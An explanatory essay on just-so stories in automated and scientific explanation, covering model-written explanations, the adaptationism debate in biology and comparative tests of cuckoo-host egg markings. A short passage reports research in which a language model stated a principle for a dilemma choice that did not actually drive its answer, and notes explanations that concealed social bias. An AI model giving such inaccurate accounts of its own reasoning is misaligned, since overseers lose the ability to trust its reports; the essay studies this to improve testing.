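# Guarding against just-so stories in automated explanations of behavior

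## What a just-so story is and why language models write them

A just-so story is an explanation that people accept because it fits what they observed and sounds plausible, although nobody has tested it in a way it could have failed. The term began as a complaint about evolutionary biology, and it is now useful in artificial intelligence (AI) research because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write explanations of behavior in bulk. Researchers ask them what a single unit of a neural network responds to, why an AI system broke a rule, or what a person wanted when choosing one product over another. The answers nearly always read well, but they may be wrong. People had trouble telling well-written explanations from correct ones long before language models existed.

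In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a study of more than 600,000 soldiers of the Second World War, and listed some of its findings. Better-educated men showed more neurotic symptoms than men with less schooling. Country men were in better spirits than city men. Southerners stood the heat of the South Sea islands better than Northerners. Why, Lazarsfeld asked, spend so much money to establish things so obvious? Grogan-Kaylor, in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, reproduces the answer: each statement was "the direct opposite of what actually was found". (For the climate item "opposite" is a little strong, since Southerners simply did no better.)

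The trick works because a reason comes to mind for either version. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* gives the sociologist Duncan Watts's reasons for both versions of the second finding. Country men would naturally be suited to the army because they were used to hard living, and city men would naturally be suited to it because they were used to crowds, dress codes and chains of command.

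Lazarsfeld imagined his readers' reaction rather than testing it, as Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor* recounts. Others have since tested such reactions in real people, with mixed results. *Obvious Theories*, a set of teaching notes, describes a 1986 study by Karl Teigen in which most students rated "Fear is stronger than love" as true, and most also rated the reverse as true. Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, gave 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and California 12 findings about teaching, some real and some reversed. The volunteers could not always tell which were real, and a finding tended to seem more obvious when it came with an explanation.

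That last effect has limits. Masnick and Zimmerman (2007), in *Bias in Evaluating Research that Confirms or Disconfirms Prior Belief*, found among 94 students that an explanation made expected results seem more obvious and unexpected results less obvious. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, found little sign that explanations biased 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Everyone in those two experiments had to explain an alternative outcome before giving a rating, and the researchers suspect that this undid the bias. So an explanation does not persuade everybody. There is firmer evidence that people can make sense of both a result and its reverse, which makes the feeling that a result makes sense weak evidence for it.

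### The term and its neighbors

The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), a collection of children's tales. In one, the elephant gets its trunk when a crocodile pulls its nose. Kipling used "just so" to mean only that the teller must not change a word. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould turned the phrase into a criticism in 1978, and he and the geneticist Richard Lewontin became the best-known critics of biologists who explained traits by whatever use they might have had.

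A just-so story can be true. City life may have prepared men for the army, but someone who believes this only because it sounds right has still accepted a just-so story. A just-so story can also be testable, so the many definitions that require untestability are too narrow. A researcher could check the city-life story by asking whether country men who had worked in large firms before the war coped as well as city men did. If the researcher offers the story as a guess to be checked this way, it is an ordinary hypothesis. It becomes a just-so story when someone accepts it because it sounds right, so the same explanation can be a hypothesis in one article and a just-so story in the next article that cites it as known.

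### Plausible, faithful, predictive

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from research on explainable AI: *plausibility* is how convincing an explanation appears to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. A third property, predictive success, is whether someone who relies on the explanation can forecast what the target (the person, animal or network under study) will do next. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

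*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic dilemma given to OpenAI's model GPT-5.2, in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The principle was a plausible explanation, but it did not decide the answer, and it led all five models asked to predict the second choice to get it wrong.

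More rarely, an explanation is faithful but neither believable nor useful for prediction. Suppose a bank's program has a bug and refuses loans by drawing a random number. "The number came out below one half" is exactly why an applicant got no loan, but the applicant will not believe it, and it does not help anyone guess the next decision. An explanation can also predict well without being believable or true. Someone who believed that the cock's crow makes the sun rise would forecast the dawn quite well.

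Real cases mix the three. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had a language model tune a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, and state why each change should help. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the stated reason matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one run, the model proposed to speed up a program by reducing cache misses (failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory). The program got faster, by 1.3% at best, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. On a second task, choosing the settings for training a neural network, the pattern reversed: 90% of the diagnoses matched the measurements, but 60% of the actions helped. Two tasks are a small sample, and Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 points in the rates for stated reasons, though the gaps of about 30 points in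 each direction are larger than that.

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations from "likely" ones, and Chacón Sartori argues that training rewards language models for the lovely kind. Watts (2014), a sociologist, makes a similar charge against his own field in *Common sense and sociological explanations*, arguing that many accounts of why people act "conflate understandability with causality".

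None of this makes every model-written explanation worthless, and Mayne and colleagues have the best evidence that many are not. Their method uses prediction to measure faithfulness. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

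gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors get 70% right without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Leaving out the 70% baseline would credit the explanation with all 79%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, Mayne and colleagues found gains between 11% and 37%. Models' explanations of their own behavior also helped more than other models' explanations of it, even when the other models were stronger. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

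### How automated explanation works

Usually, someone collects examples of a behavior, pastes them into a prompt and asks a language model (the explainer) what accounts for them. A scorer, often another language model, then either rates how well the explanation fits or uses it to predict further examples.

Suppose a shop's chatbot grants some refund requests and refuses others. The shop's engineers give fifty refusals to an explainer model, which writes that the chatbot refuses rude customers. A second model reads the same fifty refusals and rates this explanation nine out of ten.

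Like Lazarsfeld's reader, the explainer is given the outcome and only has to supply a reason. If the log had shown rude customers getting more refunds, the explainer could have written just as easily that the chatbot placates angry people. It is also unlikely to decline to give an explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) uses the term "over-abduction" for the tendency to guess at an explanation when a person might ask for more information.

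Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, measured something close to this habit. They showed five language models the first five terms of 724 number series and asked for the regularity in each. On simple arithmetic series, every model was right every time. On 100 series of random numbers, a model succeeded if it called the series random or found a rule that fitted. The average success rate was 27%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 52%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored zero. In the other cases, the models described patterns that the numbers contradicted. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones built to reason step by step did much better than the rest, so newer ones may well score higher. The researchers also used a leading prompt, which asked the models to "explain the regularity". But asking a model what a neuron detects, or why a chatbot refused, also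 assumes that there is a regularity to find.

Because text is so easy to generate, failed explanations are also less visible. A biologist who gives up a hypothesis after three years of work does so with some pain, and colleagues notice. An engineer whose explainer wrote a bad story can just generate another, and the write-up rarely mentions the discarded attempts.

The judge may also fail to catch a just-so story. Language models tend to favor text they wrote, a bias that Herrewijnen and colleagues list among the things that can distort tests of explanations. If the explainer and judge learned from similar text, they probably rate similar explanations as convincing. Ishikawa and colleagues used o3 to judge all the answers, including its own. They had first compared several candidate judges against descriptions they had labeled themselves, and o3 did best, which offers some protection.

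### How much a convincing story is worth

A convincing story is weak evidence for an explanation if the explainer can write one almost as often for false causes as for true ones. Suppose that one in five of the explanations it proposes is true, and that it can write a convincing story for 95% of true causes and 90% of false ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, 200 are true, and 190 of these are convincing. The other 800 are false, and 720 of these are convincing. So 190 of the 910 convincing explanations are true, which is about 21%, compared with 20% of all the explanations.

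An unconvincing story is actually more informative. There are 90 of those, 10 of them true, so the probability drops to 11%.

The most debatable figure is the 90% of false stories that convince a reader. It should be lower for experts, since Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning where a lay reader finds the technical terms convincing. If only half the false stories convinced, a convincing story would raise the probability that the explanation is true from 20% to 32%, which is a useful gain. But the students in Masnick and Zimmerman's study found an explained result more obvious when they already believed it. A reader like that counts the belief twice, first in the 20% and again when judging whether the story is plausible.

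To raise the probability much further, a test has to reject most false explanations. If 80% of the true stories among the 910 convincing ones pass a test, and 10% of the false ones do, 152 true and 72 false stories remain, and the probability rises to 68%. Passing the true ones matters less. Even if every true story passed, the probability would reach only 35% if half the false ones passed as well. Repeated attempts make even a good test less reliable. If each false story has a 10% chance of passing and the engineers try ten of them in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, so they need to count the attempts or save fresh data to retest the story that passes.

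### Four ways to test a story

A **null model** is a process or system that lacks the supposed cause. The shop's engineers could randomly shuffle the "refused" and "granted" labels across their records, then run the explainer and the judge again. If the stories about the shuffled records also score nine out of ten, the original score is not evidence about the chatbot.

A **comparative test** checks whether a trait occurs together with its supposed cause across related species, models or stages of training. Suppose the explainer adds that the chatbot learned to refuse rude customers from a politeness guide in its training data. The engineers can compare several chatbots, some trained with the guide and some without, to see whether those trained with it refuse rude customers more often.

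A **counterfactual test** changes the supposed cause and measures whether the behavior changes. Here the engineers would rewrite the rude requests politely, change nothing else and count how many refusals turn into refunds. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) applies this test by having a language model edit one concept at a time in a question, then comparing the concepts that changed the answer with those the explanation had implied were influential. On one task, this exposed explanations that hid the influence of social bias. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such edits are reliable for language models, which can change an answer because of a missing comma or between two identical runs. The engineers can partly address that objection by repeating each run and also trying rewrites that keep the original tone.

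**Identifiability** is whether the available data could single out one explanation among the candidates. Suppose every rude customer in the shop's log had also missed the thirty-day deadline for returns, and every polite one had met it. Rudeness and lateness would then predict the same refusals, and ten thousand more records of the same kind would not help us tell which one explains them, though a record of a polite customer with a late request might.

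## The dispute over adaptive storytelling in biology

Biologists call a trait an adaptation when natural selection spread it because of something it does. The anteater's long tongue is an easy case, because ancestors with longer tongues reached more ants and left more offspring. For many other traits the history is unknown, so a biologist has to work backwards from the living animal to a likely reason, as Lazarsfeld's reader did from the army findings. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused their colleagues of accepting such reasons without testing them. Biologists and philosophers have argued about the charge ever since.

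### The argument of 1979

The central dome of San Marco, St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher into the narrowing corner. Any dome set on round arches leaves these spaces, whether or not anyone decorates them, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spandrels to hold them.

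Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists kept making the visitor's mistake. Their case against what they called the adaptationist programme runs roughly like this:

1. Biologists split an organism into traits and assume that selection shaped each one for a job. The split itself may be wrong. The human chin is where two growing regions of the jaw meet, so it may not be a "thing" with a purpose at all.

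2. Each trait then gets a story about its use. If the trait looks badly designed, the biologist calls it a compromise with the needs of other traits, and so even a flaw counts as selection's work.

3. When a story fails, another of the same kind replaces it. Biologists once held that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they kept out large particles.

4. A story passes if it is consistent with natural selection. Somebody can always think of a use for a trait, so this standard rejects almost nothing.

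Gould and Lewontin allowed that the adaptive stories replacing failed ones might all be right. They objected that when a story failed, nobody suspected a different kind of explanation. For example, one team looked for a link between the genetic variety of deep-sea animals and the stability of their surroundings, found none, and concluded that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies.

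Gould and Lewontin considered selection the most important mechanism of evolution, but they listed several others that biologists neglected. One is genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. A new mutation with an advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established, so chance eliminates a mutation with a 1% advantage about 98 times in 100. Biologists therefore can't safely assume that a useful mutation would eventually have spread. An animal can also fit its surroundings without selection for the fit. For example, genetically identical members of a coral colony grow into different shapes in different currents.

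Other traits are by-products of selection on something else. A label at Boston's Museum of Science suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to get up from the ground. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. Traits also depend on a species' history. On windy Bahamian coasts, the land snail *Cerion* nearly always has a white, thick, squat shell, for ordinary adaptive reasons. There are two ways of growing a white shell, two of growing a thick one and three of growing a squat one, and all twelve combinations occur. Selection can explain why the snails have this kind of shell without explaining why those on different islands evolved different ways of growing it.

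Finally, an animal may put an existing part to a new use, as the mosaicists did with the spandrels. Even if blushing attracted mates, that would not explain why blood is red.

### The bluebird experiment

Their most detailed example is an experiment that the biologist David Barash published in 1976. Barash put a stuffed male near a mountain bluebird nest while the resident male was out foraging, then counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the model and to its mate. He did this three times at each of two nests, at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid eggs and twice after.

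On the first visit, the males attacked the model often and their mates somewhat less. Aggression toward the model then fell steadily, and aggression toward the mates dropped almost to zero. Barash argued that a rival near the nest could father the chicks only before the eggs were laid, so that is when a male benefits from driving off the rival, and even an unfaithful mate if he can find another. He concluded that the results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

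Gould and Lewontin agreed that the results were consistent with evolutionary theory, but offered a duller explanation, that by the second visit the male had seen the dummy before. The dummy was new to him on the first visit, when there were no eggs, and familiar on both later visits, when there were. Testing two hundred nests on the same schedule would not have separated the two explanations, just as rudeness and lateness could not be separated in the refund log. Barash could have separated them by showing the dummy for the first time to males whose mates had already laid. If paternity was the cause, these males should have left their mates alone, and if novelty was, they should have attacked about as much as the others had on the first visit.

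Another group, led by Morton, repeated the work in 1978 with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. The males never attacked their mates at any stage. The females did attack the stuffed female, and one flew off with its head. Morton's group suggested that replacement mates might be scarce among eastern bluebirds and plentiful among mountain bluebirds, so only a male mountain bluebird could risk driving away his mate out of jealousy. They wrote that both studies were still consistent with evolutionary theory, "as we presume any careful study would" be.

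The result does not show that Barash was wrong about mountain bluebirds. Counting the unmated females in both populations could have tested the new story, but Morton's group used it to reconcile the two results before anyone had done the count. Gould and Lewontin had not tested their own explanation either.

### The case for the storytellers

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote the best-known reply, *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). He called the attack on unsupported stories "fully justified", but said that the most absurd of them were generations old and that few of his colleagues still broke organisms into pieces in the way described. The bluebird paper, however, was only seven years old at the time. Mayr saw nothing wrong with trying a second adaptive hypothesis after the first had failed. People who study how birds find their way home have looked in turn at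 the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell, and nobody accuses them of telling stories. This is a fair answer to the third step of the argument, provided that each new hypothesis gets a test it could fail.

Mayr also gave examples of such tests. Fleas have bristles and spines that are supposedly adapted to the host's hair. If so, unrelated fleas on similar hosts should have evolved similar bristles, and they often have. A specialist can glance at an unfamiliar flea and correctly describe some features of its host. This is a comparative test, and its predictions about new fleas could easily have failed. Mayr's other argument was that asking what a part is for has led to discoveries. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood.

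Mayr's reply is weaker on the order in which biologists should test explanations. He argued that nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance, whereas a biologist can make selection probable by showing that it would favor the trait. He therefore recommended trying selection first and turning to chance only when every selective explanation has failed. But selection might favor a trait today that arose for some other reason, which is the confusion that the spandrels illustrate. Chance is also easier to test now than Mayr expected, because in the year of his reply Martin Kreitman introduced a way to use DNA sequences to tell selection from drift.

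Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, objected to Gould and Lewontin's rhetoric. They had compared their opponents to Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles. Queller pointed out that Pangloss also explains his own syphilis as an unavoidable by-product of Columbus's voyage, which brought chocolate to Europe, and that Gould and Lewontin favored this kind of explanation. Queller called attempts to discredit a theory by tracing it to its supporters' supposed politics "So-Just Stories".

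His more serious point was that "storytelling" is an unkind name for generating hypotheses. Biologists in the 1970s had new tools for explaining social behavior and produced ideas faster than anyone could check them, so much of what looked like credulity was a backlog of untested ideas. Queller thought that many of these ideas had since held up. He also cited a finding that many papers that mention the spandrels article consider its non-adaptive alternatives, explain why they do not work in the case at hand, and settle on an adaptive explanation. He took this to mean that the critics had achieved little. But if those papers rejected the alternatives on evidence, they did what Gould and Lewontin had asked.

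The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a stronger claim in 1995, quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001): adaptationist thinking "is not optional", and biology and medicine would collapse without it. Godfrey-Smith, also a philosopher, recalls that less than seventy years before Darwin, Kant thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass without design. A better argument for Dennett's view is that some traits seemed pointless until researchers studied them more closely. The glass frog's coloring may be an example. Ordinary tree frogs are green because of the light they absorb, and glass frogs are green because of the way they refract it. This difference seemed unimportant until researchers viewed both under infrared light. Leaves and glass frogs reflect infrared, while ordinary tree frogs absorb it and stand out. Pit vipers, which hunt by sensing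 infrared, live where glass frogs do. A biologist who had stopped at "green for camouflage" would have missed this. The proposed link to vipers still rests mainly on the overlap between the two animals' ranges.

George Williams, whose 1966 book inspired many adaptationists, called adaptation "a special and onerous concept", as Lewens notes in *Adaptation* (2008). Williams wanted biologists to use it only when they had to. Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2002) built on his work in a long defense of adaptationism. They agreed that consistency with natural selection is too low a standard, and proposed special design instead: the trait should do its supposed job so precisely, efficiently and economically that chance is not a credible explanation. They asked biologists to show that the alternatives are very unlikely before accepting any hypothesis.

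The standard of special design works better for an eye than for a male bird's temper, which has no parts whose fit to a job anyone can measure. Schaller (2002), in *The Evidentiary Standard of Special Design is a Little Bit Like Heaven*, suggested a more practical standard for psychology: a useful adaptive explanation leads to discoveries about how people think and act now, while one that only explains what everyone already knows is worth little.

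### When "by-product" is the story

Every trait develops alongside others, so a biologist can always explain one as a side effect of another. Gould and Lewontin's account of the tyrannosaur's front legs was a guess of this kind. They proposed testing it by measuring how body parts scale with one another, but anyone who accepted it only because it sounds more sophisticated than the museum's label would still be accepting a just-so story.

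A by-product claim is a causal claim that selection acted on one trait and that some connection brought the other along. Evidence can support both parts, as in an example from Gould and Lewontin. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, brain size rises with roughly the 0.2 to 0.4 power of body size, so an animal twice as heavy has a brain only about 15% to 32% larger. Many biologists, including Gould, had tried to work out what advantage this relationship brings. Then Russell Lande used breeding experiments on mice to show that selection on body size alone produces a power of 0.35, which is within the observed range, without any selection for the relationship itself. The experiments could have given a figure outside that range.

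Andrews and colleagues held that adaptive hypotheses about a trait must fail before anyone can show that it is a by-product. Lloyd (2015), a philosopher of science, replies in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* that this treats "by-product" as a label for finding nothing, when it is a hypothesis with its own supporting evidence. She accuses many adaptationists of overlooking such evidence. Her main case is the female orgasm. Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that women have orgasms for much the same reason that men have nipples. Both sexes start from the same embryonic body plan, so when selection maintains a trait in one sex, the other can develop it without being selected for it. Lloyd cites the shared tissues and nerves, along with 35 studies of 141,229 women, and judges this the best-supported account.

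Adaptationists reasonably reply that selection can sometimes break a link between two traits, so a shared origin does not by itself explain why both persist. Reeve and Sherman argued in 1993 that biologists should still compare how well animals do with and without each trait. Lloyd would rather see geneticists measure whether the link exists than see more speculation about whether selection could have broken it. A full case that a trait is a by-product probably needs both kinds of data.

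Reuse causes a similar confusion. In 1982, Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word *exaptation* for a useful feature that selection did not originally build for its current use. On the usual account, feathers first kept animals warm, which makes them adaptations for warmth and exaptations for flight. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, ask why the first of many selection pressures should have this special status. If selection later reshaped feathers for flying, they were selected for flight too. The question "Are feathers for flight?" then has different answers for their origin and for their present shape, and evidence about one may be of little help in explaining the other.

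### Disputes about facts and disputes about method

Some of these disagreements would survive any amount of data. Godfrey-Smith separates three views that share the name adaptationism:

- **Empirical adaptationism** is the claim that selection is so powerful, and faces so few constraints, that it alone can largely predict how traits turn out.

- **Explanatory adaptationism** is the claim that the apparent design of organisms is biology's most important problem and that selection solves it.

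- **Methodological adaptationism** is the advice to start by looking for adaptation and good design, whatever the answer turns out to be.

None of them implies another. Someone might think selection explains very little of evolution and still look for it first, because departures from a good design make other causes easier to notice.

Only the empirical view can be tested directly by observation. Researchers can check whether a model based on selection predicts a trait better than an equally complicated model based on something else, or they can compare species. In 1977, Clutton-Brock and Harvey compared primate species to find out why the sexes differ in size in many of them. The evidence supported competition between males more than it supported differences in how the sexes use resources. The explanatory view is largely a judgment about what matters, which no experiment will settle. Richard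 Dawkins granted that much of evolution is non-adaptive but added that this happens "only in the boring parts". The geneticist Motoo Kimura, who held that most genetic change at the molecular level is neutral, replied to critics of this sort that a true theory is worth having anyway.

The case for the methodological view depends on how it affects the biologists who follow it, which Lloyd's analysis of questions helps to show. A biologist who asks "What is the function of this trait?" has already restricted the answers to "its function is F", "its function is G" and so on. If F fails, the biologist can try G, and no number of failures is a signal to stop. The question "What evolutionary factors account for this trait?" allows the same adaptive answers, but also drift, shared development and ancestry. Lloyd is happy for biologists to try the adaptive answers first, but she doubts that those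 who begin with the narrower question ever get to the others.

Bausman (2022), in *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, thinks this criticism is too broad. Among ecologists who study which species live together, one school starts from competition between species and another starts from models that leave competition out. Both add further causes when their first model fits the data badly, so researchers who start by favoring one explanation need not get stuck with it. The bluebird researchers could safely have started from paternity if they had said beforehand which result would make them abandon it.

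Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, objects to the threefold division. She accepts that the three views are logically separate but argues that the other two always depend on the explanatory one. For example, an opponent of adaptationism can accept the advice to look for functions first if it means only that this is a good way to find them. But if it means that this is the best way to study evolution, it presupposes that functions are what most needs explaining. Novick sees this assumption in Mayr, who noticed that selection plays some part in Gould and Lewontin's alternatives and declared them "legitimate forms" of the adaptationist program. She suggests that Mayr stopped asking questions once he had found a role for selection.

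This is a convincing reading of Mayr, but the general argument depends on reserving the word "adaptationism" for bold views that exclude their rivals, and Novick herself compares it to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy. The modest claims remain, whatever they are called, and those are the ones that data can test. Her account of what counts as a rival is more useful. "Why does this snail have a white shell?" might mean "why white rather than mottled?" or "why white by this route rather than that one?" Selection may explain the first and history the second. Evidence for one explanation is then not evidence against the other, so someone has to check that two explanations answer the same question before testing them against each other.

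The two sides disagree less than their language suggests about what to do with a story once it exists. Mayr and Queller defended stories as hypotheses for testing, and Andrews and colleagues wanted the alternatives ruled out. Gould and Lewontin wanted criteria for picking the right explanation from the many plausible ones, which means naming the others and finding an observation on which they differ. They retold Francis Galton's anecdote about a visit from the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who wanted his fingerprints taken. Galton said that nobody knew the origin of the patterns. Spencer answered that one should begin with their purpose, and explained at length that the delicate mouths of the sweat glands lie in the valleys between the ridges, which protect them. Galton told him that the argument was beautiful and "deserved to be true", but that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

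## Egg markings and attention heads: testing a story by comparison

The tawny-flanked prinia is a small African bird whose eggs differ from one female to the next in color, speckles and swirls. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra writes that European scientists at first took the markings for camouflage. She studies how language models learn, and borrowed the case from Nick Davies's book *Cuckoo* as a lesson for her own field.

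In 1918 the naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested another explanation, that distinctive markings help birds spot a parasite's eggs. The cuckoo finch lays eggs that mimic those of its hosts in the nests of prinias and a few other species, and leaves the hosts to raise its chicks. If each female prinia's eggs have their own pattern, like a signature, a cuckoo finch egg will often look wrong to her and she can throw it out.

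Camouflage could still explain the variety among females, even though similar nests should favor similar eggs. Predators that hunt by sight can get used to looking for the most common form of their prey, so a female with unusual eggs may lose fewer of them. Both stories fit the prinia, so measuring more prinia eggs would do little to separate them, but comparing other species could. If Swynnerton was right, eggs should vary more in species that suffer from egg-mimicking parasites than in relatives that do not, whereas the camouflage story predicts no such difference because predators raid the nests of both.

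### Hosts, continents and islands

*Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures* (Caves, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) made this comparison for 22 species of warblers and weavers from one part of southern Zambia. Twelve were hosts of the cuckoo finch or the diederik cuckoo, and ten were not. The researchers measured nine features of the eggs' color, brightness and pattern, roughly as a bird would see them, and calculated each species' entropy, which is how unpredictable its combination of features is. Entropy is higher when each feature varies more and when the features vary independently. If blue eggs always have large spots, for example, a parasite's blue egg with large spots will match any blue host egg on both features.

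The hosts' eggs had higher entropy (p = 0.003), and the gap between the two averages was slightly larger than the standard deviation within either group. The two groups differed most clearly in how independently the features varied. Five of the "unparasitized" species are hosts elsewhere in Africa or hosts of another parasite, but counting them as hosts or leaving them out did not change the conclusion.

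*Brood Parasitism Is Linked to Egg Pattern Diversity within and among Species* (Medina, Troscianko and colleagues, 2016) compared 22 host species in Australia with 18 non-host species and also found that egg patterns varied more within the host species. Neither study rules out every other explanation. *Analysis of Egg Variation and Foreign Egg Rejection in Rüppell's Weaver* (2021) lists several that biologists have proposed, including random drift and the need for parents to find their own eggs at crowded nesting sites. Drift doesn't explain why hosts would differ from other birds, but crowding could if the hosts happened to be the species that nest close together.

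Saphra also compares continents, treating each as a stage in the contest between parasites and hosts. Nesting birds have more elaborate eggs in Africa and Australia, where the contest is old, than in Europe, where it is younger, or in North America, where she says no birds depend entirely on other species' nests. That last point is wrong, because North America has cowbirds, which Medina, Kilner and Langmore, in *From micro- to macroevolution*, count among the seven lineages that evolved this way of life.

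Cowbirds allow a sharper test because they do not mimic their hosts' eggs. Their hosts face a parasite but no forgeries, so they should have little use for signatures. *Obligate Brood Parasites as Selective Agents for Evolution of Egg Appearance* (Stokke, Moksnes and Røskaft, 2002) compared North American cowbird hosts with European hosts of the common cuckoo, which does mimic eggs. Most of the predictions held, but the difference between the continents in how much eggs vary within a single clutch was smaller than expected. Europe and North America also differ in many other ways, and measuring more species would still leave a comparison of only two continents.

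The best evidence comes from village weavers that people moved from Africa to islands. The species, a host of the diederik cuckoo in Africa, reached the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than two centuries ago and Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a parasite that mimics its eggs. *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism* (Lahti, 2006) reports that on both islands different females' eggs became more alike, while eggs within a clutch became less alike. Both changes make eggs less useful as signatures. They took about 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola.

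Lahti then placed foreign eggs in nearly 400 nests on the islands and in Africa to test whether the island birds had also lost the ability to recognize them. The island birds rejected fewer foreign eggs than the African birds did, but the difference disappeared once Lahti accounted for the changes in the island birds' own eggs. The island birds could still tell eggs apart, but those changes had made foreign eggs harder to distinguish from their own.

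Chance might explain part of this. A few founding birds carry only some of the variety of the population they left, so their descendants' eggs might be more alike. The founders' small numbers are less able to explain why clutches became less uniform on both islands. Results for another introduced host were more mixed. People released red-billed leiothrixes in Hawaii several times between 1911 and 1937, and *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports that eggs from different nests vary more in the native population, as expected, except that the hue of their markings varies more in Hawaii. The researchers suggest that leiothrixes recognize eggs by background color and ignore the markings. This explanation rescues the hypothesis, like the one about scarce mates among bluebirds, but an unpublished field experiment supports it.

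Other pressures besides parasites influence these eggs. Lahti (2008), in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color*, found that both island populations had evolved more intensely blue-green eggs, apparently in response to sunlight. Of the two African populations, the one in the sunnier climate also had the more intensely blue-green eggs. So parasites may explain why females' eggs differ from each other, and sunlight may explain which colors are common. Camouflage may matter too, since Caves and colleagues list it among the pressures that could limit how far eggs diversify.

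### Why related species are not separate data points

Caves and colleagues studied 22 species, but they could not assume these were 22 independent pieces of evidence, because related species resemble each other partly through traits inherited from a common ancestor. If one ancestral weaver had varied eggs and attracted cuckoos, ten living descendants might have both traits without either having influenced the other.

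Linguists call this Galton's problem, after the same Galton who corrected Spencer about fingerprints. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) gives the example of a claim that languages with more speakers use more distinct sounds. The trend looks very strong across all languages, but it is weak within each large region of the world and reversed in some. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas, which accounts for much of the overall trend. Jäger also cites a correlation between acacia trees and languages that use pitch to distinguish words, which two linguists published as a warning against just-so stories.

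In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a correction called independent contrasts. After two species separate, each changes on its own, so the difference between them reflects only changes since the split. Felsenstein's method therefore analyzes the differences between related species instead of the species themselves.

Suppose there are four species of warbler. P and Q separated two million years ago, and so did R and S. The ancestors of the two pairs separated seven million years before that. The numbers are invented:

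| Species | Nests parasitized (%) | Egg distinctiveness (score) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 14 |
| Q | 6 | 10 |
| R | 22 | 30 |
| S | 26 | 26 |

Treated as four separate data points, these give a correlation of 0.90 between parasitism and distinctiveness. Independent contrasts give a different answer:

1. Subtract within each pair. Q has 4 points more parasitism than P and 4 points less distinctiveness. The same is true of S and R.

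2. Scale the differences. The method assumes that traits wander at random, so the typical gap between two species grows with the square root of the time they have spent apart. P and Q have had two million years each, or four in total, so divide by √4 = 2. Each pair now gives a contrast of +2 for parasitism and −2 for distinctiveness.

3. Estimate the ancestors. With equal branches this is the plain average: 4 and 12 for the ancestor of P and Q, and 24 and 28 for the ancestor of R and S. (With unequal branches, the species on the shorter one gets more weight.)

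4. Compare the ancestors. They differ by 20 in parasitism and 16 in distinctiveness. Each had seven million years of separate evolution, and the method adds one million to each because the ancestral values are only estimates (the addition is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 1). That makes 16 in total, so divide by √16 = 4, which gives +5 and +4.

5. Correlate the three contrasts. Since P minus Q would have been as good as Q minus P, the signs are arbitrary, and the calculation has to measure from zero and not from the average. The result is (−4 − 4 + 20) ÷ √(33 × 24), or 0.43.

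Replacing the four species with three contrasts lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.43. In both pairs of close relatives, the species with more parasites had less distinctive eggs.

The correction hardly changed the result for the real birds. Caves and colleagues used a more general method of the same kind, and their estimate of the difference between hosts and other species stayed the same to two decimal places. Close relatives in their sample were no more alike in entropy than distant ones, probably because egg traits evolve quickly. The correction was approximate, because they had to assemble the family trees from several sources and estimate the branch lengths.

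### A trait that arose once

The positive correlation in the warbler example comes entirely from the deepest contrast. One event in the ancestor of R and S, such as a move to a new habitat, could have increased both parasitism and distinctiveness. Even if that ancestor had left two hundred descendants instead of two, the event would still have happened only once.

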